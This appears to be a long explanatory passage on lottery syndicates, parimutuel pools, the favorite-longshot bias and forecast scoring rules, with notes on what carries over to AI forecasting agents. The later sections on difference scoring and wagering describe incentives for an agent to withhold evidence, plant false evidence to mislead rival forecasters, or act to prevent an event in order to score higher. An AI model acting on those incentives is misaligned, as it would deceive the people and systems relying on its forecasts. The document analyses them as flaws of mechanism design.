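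A syndicate that buys every combination is certain to win the jackpot but may have to share it. Moffitt and Ziemba consider a lottery with 1,000 numbers and no operator's cut, in which 1,000 people each buy a random $1 ticket and a syndicate buys one ticket for each number, making a pool of $2,000. The syndicate takes the whole pool if nobody in the crowd holds the winning number and $1,000 if one person does, and each of these outcomes has a 36.8% chance. On average it collects $1,263, a profit of 26%. The syndicate doesn't need to know more than the crowd, and the crowd doesn't need to favor particular numbers. The crowd loses because its members choose separately, so they duplicate some numbers and leave others uncovered.

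When the operator takes a cut, the syndicate also needs a rollover. Moffitt and Ziemba prove that the syndicate can expect a profit whenever the rollover is at least as large as the operator's cut of all the money bet on the draw. A second syndicate can make the bet unprofitable for both by adding its own money.

Groups have tried to buy every combination, including in New South Wales in 1986 and in Virginia and Ireland in 1992. Abrams and Garibaldi report that the Virginia group bought only about 70% of the combinations but won anyway. Walker notes that syndicates in Ireland twice had to share the jackpot and still made a profit, after which the operator redesigned the game. Buying millions of tickets in a few days is hard, and lottery operators don't welcome it. When either Moffitt or Ziemba offered to buy a whole pool by check, the lottery's manager threatened to call the state police.

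### The lowest unique number

A Swedish gambling company ran a game in which each player picked a positive whole number, and the player with the lowest number that nobody else had picked won a fixed prize. A unique low number was more likely to win than a unique high one, but this gave every player a reason to pick low numbers.

With three players and the numbers 1, 2 and 3, each player in equilibrium picks 1 about 46% of the time, and 2 and 3 about 27% each. Every number then gives a 29% chance of winning, so nobody gains by switching. *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (Östling, Wang and colleagues, 2011) works out the equilibrium for a large and uncertain number of players, and compares it with choices in the Swedish game and in a smaller laboratory version.

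The two sets of players behaved similarly. *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games*, an earlier version of the study, reports that people in early rounds picked very low and very high numbers too often and avoided round numbers. Their choices then moved surprisingly close to equilibrium. A model in which people make some errors and differ in how many steps ahead they reason could explain the main departures from equilibrium.

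Lotto players have been much slower to drop their habits. One likely reason is that the winning number in the Swedish game depends on what people chose, so past results show which numbers the crowd has neglected. In lotto the winning numbers are random, and players can tell that a combination is crowded only from the size of a prize that most of them never win.

### Why people buy tickets

Lotteries pay out only 50% to 60% of the money bet, while Matheson and Grote put the figure at 89% for slot machines and 97% for blackjack. The evidence is mixed on whether people play lotteries because they overrate their chances. Cook and Clotfelter (1991), in *The Peculiar Scale Economies of Lotto*, suggest that people judge the odds by how often somebody wins, which would explain why lotto sells more tickets per person in large states even though the odds there are longer. But in a 1995 survey of 2,029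 people in the UK, which Walker describes, about a third overestimated the chances of winning, a third underestimated them and a third were roughly right.

Jackpot size seems to affect lottery sales beyond its effect on a ticket's expected value. *Buying a dream* (Forrest, Simmons and Chesters) found this in UK data, and a 1996 promotion in Austria points the same way. The operator doubled every prize for one draw, which reduced its cut from 56% to about 13%, and sold around 20 million tickets. A double-rollover draw that year, without the promotion, sold more than 32 million, although players lost nearly three times as much per ticket on average. This was a single promotion, and some players may not have heard about it, but the result is hard to explain if buyers care mainly about expected value.

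Walker argues that people pay for the fun of taking part. They keep buying a few tickets at a time, so the money they lose is the price of a small entertainment. *Entertainment Poverty and the Demand for State Lotteries* adds that, for most players, a lottery is one of the few ways to turn a small stake into a large prize. This may matter more to poor households, which spend the largest share of their income on tickets.

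### What could apply to AI agents

Lottery players' taste for jackpots is little evidence about AI agents. A language model might have picked up a similar taste from human writing, but lottery sales don't show that it has. Choosing birthdays as lottery numbers is also a human habit, but AI agents could crowd onto the same choices for other reasons. Copies of one model that receive the same question could easily give the same answer, and would then have to share the reward whenever they were right.

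Hauser-Rethaller and König derive the incentive to differ for risk-neutral players, so it doesn't depend on a taste for risk. It also survives when some outcomes are more likely than others. Suppose a box holds two red balls and one black, three agents each bet $1 on the color of the next ball, and two of them have called red. If the third also calls red, it gets $1 back two-thirds of the time, or 67 cents on average. If it calls black, it takes all $3 a third of the time, or $1 on average. So it does better by calling black, even if it knows what is in the box. Human forecasters sometimes differ from the field on purpose for similar reasons.

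Like the syndicate, a developer who enters many agents in a shared-prize contest could have them cover different outcomes and beat agents that choose separately, even if none of them forecasts better. Attitudes to risk would also matter. An agent trained only to maximize its average reward should have bought a ticket in the Texas draw of April 2007, which the investor in Abrams and Garibaldi's example should have ignored because of the risk.

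## Why pools misprice, in models and laboratory tests

Economists have built several models in which the favorite-longshot bias arises even though every bettor is risk-neutral and calculates correctly. These explanations are the most likely to carry over to AI agents, because they depend on what bettors know and when they have to commit their money. In some models, the bias comes from disagreement among bettors. In others, it comes from private information that shows up only in the final odds, or from informed bettors who stop betting before they have corrected the crowd's error. Under other conditions, the same models predict accurate odds or a reverse bias, in which favorites are the worse bets.

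### Bettors who disagree

The economist Mukhtar Ali showed in 1977 that disagreement among bettors is enough to make a pool misprice. Suppose two horses race and the favorite's true chance of winning is 70%. Many risk-neutral bettors have $1 each, and their estimates of that chance are spread evenly from 50% to 90%, so the average estimate is correct. For now, the track takes no cut.

As in the earlier race with a 90% favorite, the odds settle where the favorite's share of the money equals the fraction of bettors who think its chance of winning is higher than that share. Here that share is 64.3%. A $1 bet on the favorite then returns $1.09 on average, while a $1 bet on the longshot returns 84 cents.

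According to formulas in Whelan's lecture notes, if p is the favorite's true chance and beliefs range evenly from p − σ to p + σ, the favorite's share of the money is (p + σ)/(1 + 2σ). In the example that is 0.9/1.4, or about 64%. The odds are correct when everyone agrees, because σ is then zero, and when the horses are evenly matched, because disagreement only moves shares toward 50%. A reverse bias is possible only if the crowd overrates the favorite. With the spread of beliefs in the example, the average bettor would have to put the favorite's chance at 78% for its share of the money to match its true 70% chance, and above 78% for the favorite to be the worse bet.

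The formula also roughly reproduces the way racetrack returns fall at long odds. With a 5% take and beliefs within five percentage points of the truth, a bet on a horse with a 90% chance of winning returns 99 cents per dollar on average, while a bet on a horse with a 10% chance returns 70 cents.

Each bettor again backs one horse outright, while the combined odds are too moderate. Because the stake is fixed, a bet reflects which side of the price the bettor's belief lies on but not how far away it is, so bettors who give a horse a 66% chance and a 90% chance make the same bet. Kelly bettors avoid this problem by staking more when they disagree more with the price. *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) proves that, when all traders share one attitude to risk, the Kelly bettors' attitude is the only one that makes prices always equal the average belief.

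Disagreement also makes the odds underreact to news. If a report raised every bettor's estimate by seven points, the favorite's share in the example would rise by only five. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) proves a similar result for risk-neutral traders with limited money who start out with different beliefs. The price underreacts to information even though the traders learn from the price, and it underreacts more when they disagree more.

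Nobody records what bettors at a racetrack believe, so this is hard to check there. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2015), in *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices*, estimated the mix of beliefs that would best explain betting data. In their estimate, 70% of bettors hold almost exactly correct beliefs and the rest disagree widely. This model fitted the data better than existing explanations based on bettors' preferences. Because the beliefs are inferred from prices, the result is weaker evidence than a record of beliefs would be, but it suggests that a pool can misprice horses even when most bettors' beliefs are nearly correct.

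### Who stays when the track takes a cut

If the track in the example takes 10%, every payout shrinks, so a bettor must disagree more with the odds before a bet looks worthwhile.

| | No take | 10% take |
|---|---|---|
| Favorite's share of the money | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Payout on a winning $1, favorite | $1.56 | $1.40 |
| Payout on a winning $1, longshot | $2.80 | $2.52 |
| Beliefs that lead to a bet on the favorite | above 64.3% | above 71.4% |
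| Beliefs that lead to a bet on the longshot | below 64.3% | below 60.3% |
| Bettors who stay out | none | 28% |
| Average return per $1, favorite | $1.09 | $0.98 |
| Average return per $1, longshot | $0.84 | $0.76 |

Bettors who put the chance between 60.3% and 71.4% withdraw, including everyone who correctly puts it at 70%. Those who are correct would get back an average of 98 cents per dollar, so they have no reason to bet. Everybody left in the pool is wrong by at least 1.4 points, and most are wrong by much more. The withdrawals don't change the relative odds, because they happen to come from the two sides in the same proportion as the money, 64.3 to 35.7.

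That coincidence depends on the even spread of beliefs. If beliefs still ran from 50% to 90% but thinned out steadily on both sides of 70%, the favorite would draw 66.4% of the money without a take. With a take, 46% of the bettors would stay out and the favorite would draw 65.9%, so the take would make the bias slightly worse.

An operator might be happy to lose these people. Whelan calculates that, with realistic beliefs, the most profitable take is above 10%. In the example with evenly spread beliefs, it is about 15.5%, which drives out almost half the bettors. A developer who charged AI agents to enter a pool, hoping to keep out the uninformed, could drive away the agents with the most accurate forecasts and keep those with the strongest opinions.

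The take also explains how a well-informed majority can coexist with bad odds. Suppose that 70% of the bettors know the favorite has a 70% chance of winning, and the other 30% have estimates spread from 50% to 90%. Without a take, the informed bettors would keep backing the favorite until it had 70% of the money. With a 10% take, a bet on the favorite makes money on average only if the favorite's share is below 63%, and the other bettors alone keep its share at 64.3%. The informed bettors therefore don't bet, and the odds are as wrong as they would be without them.

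### Private information that comes out too late

*Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) models bettors who start with the same belief, each receive a private clue, and all bet at the last moment. Unlike Ali's bettors, they would change their minds if they saw that others disagreed. But the final odds, which reveal a good deal about what the others knew, appear only after betting has closed.

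Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) give a simple illustration in *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions*. Two horses, A and B, start out equally likely to win, and each bettor has a two-thirds chance of picking the winner. When the betting closes, A has exactly one more bet than B. The other bets cancel out, so the chance that A wins is two-thirds, however many people have bet. A's share of the pool depends heavily on their number:

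- With one bettor, A has 100% of the money. The pool is too confident, and the bias is reversed.
- With three bettors, A has two-thirds of the money, which is correct.
- With 101 bettors, A has 50.5% of the money, and the odds greatly understate its chance.

Larger margins produce larger errors. If A has seven of the ten bets, the three bets against it cancel three of those, and each of the remaining four doubles the odds in A's favor. The odds are then 16 to 1, a 94% chance, but A has only 70% of the money. Disagreement of Ali's kind would produce no bias in this race, because neither horse was a favorite until the bets were placed.

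The bias grows with the number of bettors and the quality of their clues. With unlimited bettors and independent clues, anyone could identify the winner with certainty from the odds, even if the favorite had only slightly more than half the money. Real races are less predictable because some things, such as how the ground will suit a horse, are unknown to everyone. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this shared uncertainty weakens the bias among favorites.

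Weak clues, or too few bettors for the number of possible outcomes, have the opposite effect. An outcome's popularity is then mostly an accident, and the people who chose it share the prize without having had a better chance of winning. In one version of the model with 100 possible outcomes, an outcome needs about 2.5% of the money, two and a half times its equal share, before its popularity counts as good news about its chances. Lotteries are the extreme case because nobody has any clues, so popular combinations always return less. Bets on complicated combinations of horses fall between lotteries and simpler racing bets. This agrees with work by Peter Asch and Richard Quandt in the 1980s, which found a weaker or reversed bias in bets on such combinations.

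The effect also occurs when bettors can split their money between horses. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a race with two horses and two bettors, each of whom has a clue about which horse will win. If the clues are right 75% of the time, each bettor in equilibrium puts about 78% of their money on the horse their clue favors. When both clues favor the same horse, it has a 90% chance of winning but only about 78% of the money, because neither bettor knew that the other had the same evidence.

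A take should make this kind of bias stronger because people with middling beliefs drop out first. Each remaining bet then carries more information, so a given split of the money is evidence of a more lopsided race. The explanation based on evenly spread disagreement predicts that a take won't change the split. An experiment that varied only the take could therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

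Taken literally, the model also implies that risk-neutral people who share the same starting belief, and who know that everyone else is equally rational, would not bet against each other for money once the operator takes a cut. Anyone's willingness to bet would suggest to the others that this person knows something. Ottaviani and Sørensen avoid this problem by assuming that every bettor gets some pleasure from taking part. Agents that got no such pleasure would need a subsidy or would have to be required to play.

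Whether late surprises matter in practice depends on how well bettors can guess the final odds. Whelan thinks they have a good idea, because tracks update the displayed odds at least every minute. The well-informed late betting in Japan suggests otherwise. Ottaviani and Sørensen's account allows for some early betting, because someone with a large amount to bet on public information may want to take a good bet before others do.

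### Informed money that stops short

A wealthy bettor who knows that the favorite has a 70% chance of winning, and sees only 64.3% of the pool bet on it, has a reason to stop betting before that share reaches 70%. Each extra dollar lowers the payout on every dollar the bettor has already staked. Rufus Isaacs worked out in 1953 how much such a bettor should stake.

Suppose a favorite has a 70% chance of winning, and the pool holds $10,000, of which $6,430 is on the favorite, with no take. A bettor who staked another $1,900 on the favorite would raise its share of the pool to 70%, but would make nothing on average because the odds would then be fair. The stake with the highest average profit is about $890. It earns an average of $37 and raises the favorite's share to only 67.2%, almost three points below its chance of winning.

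Competition shrinks the remaining error. If two such bettors each choose their stake while taking the other's as given, the share rises to 68.2%, and with ten it rises to 69.5%. A large pool with many informed bettors should therefore be close to correct, at least where there is no take. A pool with one strong AI agent among many weak ones might not be, and a bigger bankroll would not help, because the agent is already choosing to bet less than it could.

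This kind of restraint preserves part of whatever error the rest of the crowd has made, so the bias can go in either direction. The usual favorite-longshot bias results if the crowd spreads its money too evenly, and the reverse bias results if it bets too heavily on the favorite.

William Hurley and Lawrence McDonough proposed in 1995 that the take stops informed bettors in a similar way. In their model, some people bet more or less at random, and others know the horses' chances and bet only when they expect a profit. In a two-horse race where the favorite has a 70% chance of winning, the random bets split evenly. With no take, informed bettors would back the favorite until it had 70% of the pool. With a 10% take they stop at 63%, where a dollar bet returns an average of one dollar on the favorite and 73 cents on the longshot. With a 17% take they stop at 58.1%, and the longshot returns 59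 cents.

The take creates a band of wrong odds that nobody has a reason to correct. At a 10% take, informed bettors back the favorite if its share is below 63% and the longshot if the favorite's share is above 73%. Between those shares, they don't bet. If the uninformed crowd had put 80% of its money on the favorite, informed bettors would bring the favorite's share down only to 73%, leaving a reverse bias. In 1996, Dek Terrell and Amy Farmer added the cost of acquiring information, which widens the band because informed bettors must then recover that cost as well as the take.

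This account makes the clearest prediction, that the bias should disappear when betting and information are free. It does not easily explain the differences between American racetracks. Green and colleagues object that random betting could explain them only if it were much more common at some tracks than at others.

### Laboratory pools with six outcomes

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what each person knows, and so can calculate the correct odds and compare them with the pool's. *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices* (Plott, Wit and Yang, 2003) reports this comparison in a simple setting and a more complicated one. The pools combined people's information in both. The odds in the simple setting were closest to those of a model in which everyone also learns from the betting, while models in which people use only their own clues fitted better in the complicated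 one. Some participants bluffed or waited until the last moment to bet, which kept information out of the odds.

The harder setting has six equally likely outcomes, labeled A to F. The computer picks the winner, and each participant then privately sees three random draws from an urn that holds five balls with the winning letter and two with each of the others. Three matching letters make that outcome 75.8% likely, two make it 49% likely, and three different letters make each of those outcomes 23.8% likely. No participant knows much alone, but the group's combined draws are usually enough to identify the winner.

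The experimenters added a bonus to the pool instead of deducting a take, so betting was profitable on average. The final odds still understated the probability of the two most likely outcomes and overstated that of the other four. The bias can therefore arise without a take, which counts against the idea that costs alone keep bettors from correcting the odds.

The original data have been lost. Kálovcová and Ortmann (2009), in *Understanding the Plott-Wit-Yang Paradox*, repeated the experiment with 109 students in nine sessions of 16 rounds each. They used neither a take nor a bonus, but participants lost a quarter of any money they didn't bet. In pilot tests, people staked 78% of their money with a bonus and 64% without one, which fits the idea that payouts determine how much money, and with it how much information, enters a pool.

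The odds in the repeat were far from those that all the clues together implied. Kálovcová and Ortmann measured the distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The pool's distance averaged 0.495 and was still 0.489 in the last eight rounds. The pool did combine some of the participants' information, since the average of their starting beliefs was further off, at 0.634. But the most accurate participant in each round started out closer than the pool, at 0.380, so anyone who could have identified that person would have done better to ask them.

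The repeat also reproduced the puzzle in the title. The odds looked as if people had ignored one another and bet everything on their own best guess, although the pool was clearly combining information. This happens because different behavior can produce identical odds. Suppose one person's clue favors A and another's favors B. The money is evenly split whether each bets everything on their own clue or each notices what the other is doing and divides their money between A and B.

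Participants bet about a third of their money on outcomes they would have ignored if they had relied only on their own clues. Their bets were closer to the current odds than to their clues, especially when the two conflicted, and they followed the odds more in later rounds. Their measured risk aversion did not affect how much they bet.

In *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2007), Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues tried to remove the bias by changing the rules. Groups of 9 to 19 undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology received the same kind of clues and bet into a pool that again included a bonus. To discourage waiting, the researchers raised the ticket price every second, from 90 to 210 units of play money over two minutes. In some rounds, participants then bet again with the same clues, in a second pool that paid out separately. They could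 see the odds from the first pool but did not yet know the winner.

If the bias comes from information that people learn too late to use, a second chance to bet should reduce it. The results are below, with outcomes ranked by how many tickets people bought on them.

| Rank in the odds | Share of tickets, first betting (90 rounds) | Share of wins | Share of tickets, repeated betting (42 rounds) | Share of wins |
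|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.8% | 67.8% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 17.3% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |

In the first round of betting, the pool's odds understated the chances of the two most likely outcomes and overstated those of the three least likely. After the betting was repeated, the pool's estimate for the most likely outcome was almost exactly right. Axelrod and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from people betting before the odds have settled, not from human psychology, and that this resolves a long-standing debate.

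That goes too far, because the bottom three outcomes still drew 6% of the tickets in the repeated betting and never won. If their true combined chance were 6%, there would be about a 7% chance of no win in 42 rounds, so we can't tell from the data whether the odds on unlikely outcomes had become accurate or still overstated their chances. Racetrack longshots also have much smaller chances than most outcomes in this experiment, so it may have been a weak test of whether people have difficulty with very small probabilities. But the improvement at the top is what Ottaviani and Sørensen's model predicts when people can revise their bets after a surprise, and the rising ticket price and the bonus were the same in both stages.

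Even the improved pools didn't reflect all the information participants had. In the rounds without a repeat, the pool ranked the winner first 71% of the time, while someone who had seen every participant's clues would have done so about 98% of the time. The pool still did better than 96% of the participants could have done with only their own clues. The exceptions were those who drew three matching letters.

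### Betting in turn, with and without stated beliefs

Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets*, used a simpler pool that makes individual decisions easier to study. At a laboratory in Strasbourg, 128 people took part in groups of eight. In each of 20 rounds, the computer chose one of two colors with equal probability. Each bettor had one token and a private clue that was right 75% of the time. They bet in turn, and each could see the earlier bets and the current odds. There was no take, and bets were final.

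In four groups, participants only placed bets. In four others, a separate group of observers also estimated the probabilities. In the last four, the bettors themselves stated a probability before every bet, whether it was their own or someone else's. Each estimate earned up to 15 euro cents under a quadratic scoring rule, which is related to the Brier score, so these bettors were paid both from a pool and for their own accuracy in the same session.

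| | Bets only | Bets, with observers | Bets and stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final odds, in percentage points | 29.9 | 28.0 | 21.0 |
| Share of the information that the pool could have captured | 50% | 53% | 68% |
| Pools with at most 75% on a color whose chance was at least 90% | 87.5% | 68.8% | 43.8% |
| Bets on the longshot against one's own clue, when possible | 10.6% | 11.5% | 3.1% |

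Part of these large errors was unavoidable, because eight equal bets can move the odds only in steps of 12.5 percentage points, and the first bettor has to choose without seeing any of the others' clues. The second row allows for this by comparing the actual pool with one in which each bettor could see all the earlier clues, on a scale where random betting scores zero.

The bias appeared again without a take, and it shrank when the bettors had to state probabilities. Having observers state probabilities while watching the bettors made little difference. All four groups whose bettors stated probabilities captured more information than any of the other eight. But every group faced the same 20 sets of clues, so the result covers less variety than the number of bets suggests.

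Koessler and colleagues think that stating a probability distracts people from the longshot's attractive payout. It might also simply make people more careful. The researchers acknowledge that randomness alone would produce the same bias in a pool like theirs, since someone who bets by coin toss pushes the odds toward 50%. AI agents that sometimes answer at random would have the same effect, even without a preference for longshots or a strategic reason to bet on them.

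Most bets fit a sensible rule described by Koessler and colleagues, in which a bettor works out the likely clues behind the earlier bets, combines them with a private clue, and bets as though the current odds were final. This rule matched 81% of decisions in the first two kinds of group and 87% where bettors stated their beliefs. A cruder rule, in which bettors respond to the odds and their own clue but learn nothing from the order of earlier bets, matched between 66% and 76%. Bettors evidently learned from earlier bets, as in the six-outcome pools, but neglected how later bets would change their payout.

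Pools do not cause all of these mistakes, though they may amplify them. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2005 internet experiment by Mathias Drehmann, Jörg Oechssler and Andreas Roider in which the price was automatically fair, given what earlier bets had revealed. The best policy was always to follow one's own clue, but people did so only 50% to 66% of the time and often bet on the longshot when their clue pointed the other way.

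The stated beliefs nearly allow a comparison that racetrack records don't, between what people bet and what the same people say when paid for accuracy. After the last bet, the bettors' stated probabilities missed the correct figure by an average of 9.1 points, while the odds their bets produced missed it by 21.0. The comparison is not quite fair to the pool, because people stated their final beliefs after seeing most or all of the bets but placed their own bets at different points along the way. Observers, who saw the same kind of betting history and received the same payment for accuracy but had no money in the pool, missed by 30.3 points in their final estimates.

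## Theory of paying the difference from rivals or a share of a pool

A bettor in a pool has to guess what everyone else will bet, because their bets set the payout. A zero-sum reward can avoid this by subtracting the rivals' scores from an agent's own, which leaves honest reporting as the best policy. Honest reporting is usually not the best policy when the reward divides a fixed sum in proportion to stakes or scores.

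### Why subtraction leaves honesty alone

Suppose n agents forecast an event. Agent i reports r_i, the outcome is x, and s is a strictly proper score such as the Brier score. Difference scoring pays agent i

s(r_i, x) − (sum of the rivals' scores)/(n − 1).

The agent's expected payment is therefore its own expected score minus the rivals' expected average. Its report affects only its own score, so the report that maximizes its expected score also maximizes its expected payment. Because the score is strictly proper, that report is the agent's true belief. The payments sum to zero because each agent's score is added once to its own payment, and 1/(n − 1) of it is subtracted from the payment of each of the n − 1 others.

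For example, under the Brier score, an agent that believes an event is 70% likely but reports 80% loses 0.01 on average compared with reporting 70%, whether its rivals report 50% or 90%.

In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak treated the rivals' reports as fixed. Witkowski and colleagues prove that an agent still does best by reporting its true belief when rivals know things it doesn't. For example, an agent might believe an event is 70% likely and be sure that its only rival already knows the outcome. It expects to lose 0.21 if it reports 70%, and more if it reports anything else.

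Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) prove in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* that difference scoring is the only smooth payment rule that sums to zero, treats all agents alike, rewards honesty and never lets one agent's improvement help another.

### What the proof does not cover

The proof assumes that the agent cares only about its expected score. Suppose a risk-averse agent believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, and its only rival has reported 50%. If the agent reports honestly, it gains 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.24 if it doesn't. Moving its report toward 50% shrinks both amounts, and a move of a few points barely lowers its expected score. A risk-seeking agent would exaggerate its disagreement instead. An agent competing for a prize based on rank isn't maximizing its expected score either.

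The agent must also be unable to influence its rivals. With one rival and the Brier score, an honest agent's expected reward is the square of the gap between its belief and the rival's report. If the agent believes 90% and the rival reports 50%, the expected reward is 0.16. Sharing its evidence would move the rival to 90% and reduce the reward to zero, while planting false evidence that moved the rival to 30% would raise it to 0.36. Under absolute scoring, neither would affect the agent's reward. Difference scoring therefore gives the agent a reason to forecast honestly, but also a reason to withhold evidence or lie about it.

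In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) suggest that this may be why most forecasts on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open have blank comments. They did not consider deliberate misinformation an urgent problem on such sites, but it has occurred on betting markets. In 2017 a little-known group, Delphi Analytica, published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a bet on her re-election on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The people behind the poll may have cared more about trolling than profit, but anyone who bet against the move could have made money.

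An agent that can influence the event is a problem under any scoring rule, but difference scoring adds a new motive to interfere. Suppose an agent reports 50% and its rival reports 90%. The agent's own Brier score is 0.75 whether or not the event happens, so absolute scoring gives it no reason to prefer either outcome. Under difference scoring, the agent loses 0.24 if the event happens and gains 0.56 if it doesn't, so it would score higher by preventing the event.

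The scoring rule also affects which questions forecasters choose to answer. If the crowd puts an event at 5% and a forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen, saying so gains only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters average gains of about 0.05 or more, so answering would lower such a forecaster's average. Rewarding the total instead of the average fixes this, but it encourages people to answer questions they know nothing about.

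### Stakes of different sizes

Lambert and colleagues extended difference scoring to agents that stake different amounts. If agent i stakes m_i and earns a score s_i between 0 and 1, its net payment is

m_i × (s_i − the stake-weighted mean score).

The payments sum to zero because stake-weighted differences from a stake-weighted mean cancel. The mean includes the agent's own score, so raising s_i also raises the amount subtracted. But if M is the total staked, each extra point still raises the agent's payment by m_i(1 − m_i/M). This is positive as long as someone else has a stake, so honest reporting, which maximizes the agent's expected score, also maximizes its expected payment.

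Suppose the three agents from the first example take part, with A and C staking $10 each and B staking $20. The event has a 70% chance of happening.

| Agent | Report | Stake | Net payment if yes | Net payment if no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $10 | −$1.40 | +$2.60 | −$0.20 |
| B | 70% | $20 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| C | 90% | $10 | +$1.00 | −$3.00 | −$0.20 |

B has the best forecast and earns the most on average, but it makes 40 cents whatever happens. To do this, it doesn't need to know anything about the event, only that its rivals disagree and roughly where the middle of their forecasts is. In this example, any report between about 64% and 73% would guarantee a profit. Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that the rewards therefore don't necessarily go to the best-informed participants.

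The same thing happens when stakes are equal. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone who reports the average forecast can't get a worse Brier score than the forecasters' average score. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions so that people can't copy it. Copying adds no information, and forecasts that people copy and then forget to update make the crowd slower to react to news. Copying can still be honest, since the crowd's forecast may be the best guess of someone who knows nothing else.

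Stakes solve the problem of puppet accounts. With equal-weight difference scoring, a forecaster could open many accounts and make terrible forecasts with them to lower the average that its main account has to beat. Under the wagering rule, those accounts would also need stakes, and their losses would cancel out the main account's gains. Lambert and colleagues show that a group acting together does best when every member reports honestly. But little money changes hands under this rule. Nobody can more than double their stake, and the worst loss in the table is $3 out of $10.

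An agent can gain slightly by misreporting its belief when the amount that others stake is related to the outcome. It keeps more of each extra point when its rivals stake more, so it should shift its report toward the outcome that tends to come with large stakes. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three players. One knows nothing and another knows the outcome. The third sometimes learns that the event won't happen, and bets only then. The uninformed player should believe 50% but does best by reporting about 49%. The bias is small even here, and it shrinks as more agents join.

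The wagering rule is closely related to a parimutuel pool. Lambert and colleagues start with a pool without a take and multiply every gain and loss by the winners' share of the money. If 30% of the money was on the winning horse, each winning dollar would normally make a profit of $2.33 and each losing dollar would be lost entirely. Under the new rule, a winning dollar makes 70 cents and a losing dollar loses 30 cents. Risk-neutral bettors can then ignore the odds and should back whichever side they think is more likely. Replacing "right or wrong" with a proper score gives them a reason to report an exact probability. Ordinary pools pay more for unpopular winners, which makes them exciting but also hard to use for honest forecasts.

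### When a betting pool works like a log score

A pool with unchanged payouts can also reward honest reporting by Kelly bettors, who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. Kelly (1956) derived this policy in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* for a gambler who reinvests all winnings and wants their money to grow as fast as possible in the long run.

Suppose a pool has no take and outcome x has a share q(x) of the money, so that a dollar on x returns 1/q(x). A gambler who divides all their money among the outcomes, with a fraction b(x) on each, ends up with b(x)/q(x) times as much as before. The logarithm of this is

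ln b(x) − ln q(x).

The first term is the log score of a forecaster who reports b. A gambler whose bets are too small to move the odds can't change the second term, so they do best by setting b equal to their beliefs, with 70% of their money on an outcome they think is 70% likely. Kelly wrote that "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!"

The expression is also a difference score, the gambler's log score minus the pool's. This explains why a Kelly bettor behaves honestly in a pool where others don't. Kelly stressed that the logarithm matters because reinvested bets multiply together, not because of how much people value money. Putting everything on one outcome each time may give the highest average wealth, but the gambler would almost certainly go broke. For someone who can bet one dollar a week and can't reinvest, Kelly recommended putting the whole dollar on the outcome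 with the highest expected return.

If everyone in the pool is a Kelly bettor, each bettor's wealth reflects their accuracy. After each event, a bettor's share of the total wealth is multiplied by b(x)/q(x). After many events, their share is proportional to their starting wealth times the product of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes, which is the exponential of their total log score. Metaculus used a similar exponential formula to divide tournament prizes until March 2024.

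Suppose two bettors start with $100 each. One always says 70% and the other always says 50%. If seven of the first ten events happen, the bettor who says 70% will have $139 and the other will have $61. If 70 of the first 100 happen, the bettor who says 50% will have about five cents.

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the market price then updates by Bayes' rule, as if each bettor were a hypothesis and their wealth the probability that it is correct. The pool quickly comes to follow its best member. If n bettors start with equal wealth, the pool's total log score trails the best bettor's by at most ln(n), which is 2.3 for ten bettors, no matter how many events there are. This is a strong argument for using pools to combine forecasts, but it depends on every bettor following the Kelly rule.

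### The same pool with a risk-neutral agent

Suppose a small risk-neutral agent has $1 in the same pool, and the pool splits it between yes and no according to the agent's report. The agent believes the event has a 60% chance, and the rest of the field says 80%. A dollar on yes returns $1.25 if it wins, so the agent expects 0.6 × $1.25 = $0.75 from it. A dollar on no returns $5.00 if it wins, so the agent expects 0.4 × $5.00 = $2.00. The agent therefore expects $1.25 from honestly reporting 60%, but $2.00 from reporting 0%.

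If the field says 50%, both sides return $2.00. A dollar on yes is worth $1.20 and a dollar on no is worth 80 cents, so the agent's best report is 100%. Its belief is 60% in both cases, and all that changed was the field. More generally, an agent with belief p that reports r when the field says q expects

p × r/q + (1 − p) × (1 − r)/(1 − q).

This is a straight line in r, so the best report is always 0% or 100% unless p equals q. If the agent agrees with the field, every report earns $1.00 on average, so it has no incentive to report honestly. A developer who saw a report of 0% could conclude only that the agent's belief was below the field's.

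A larger agent makes a less extreme report because its own report moves the odds. The table below shows the best report for an agent that believes the probability is 60% when all its rivals report 80% and everyone stakes the same amount.

| Agents in the pool | Best report, risk-neutral | Best report, Kelly bettor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 53% | 66% |
| 5 | 35% | 64% |
| 10 | 0% | 63% |
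| Very many | 0% | 60% |

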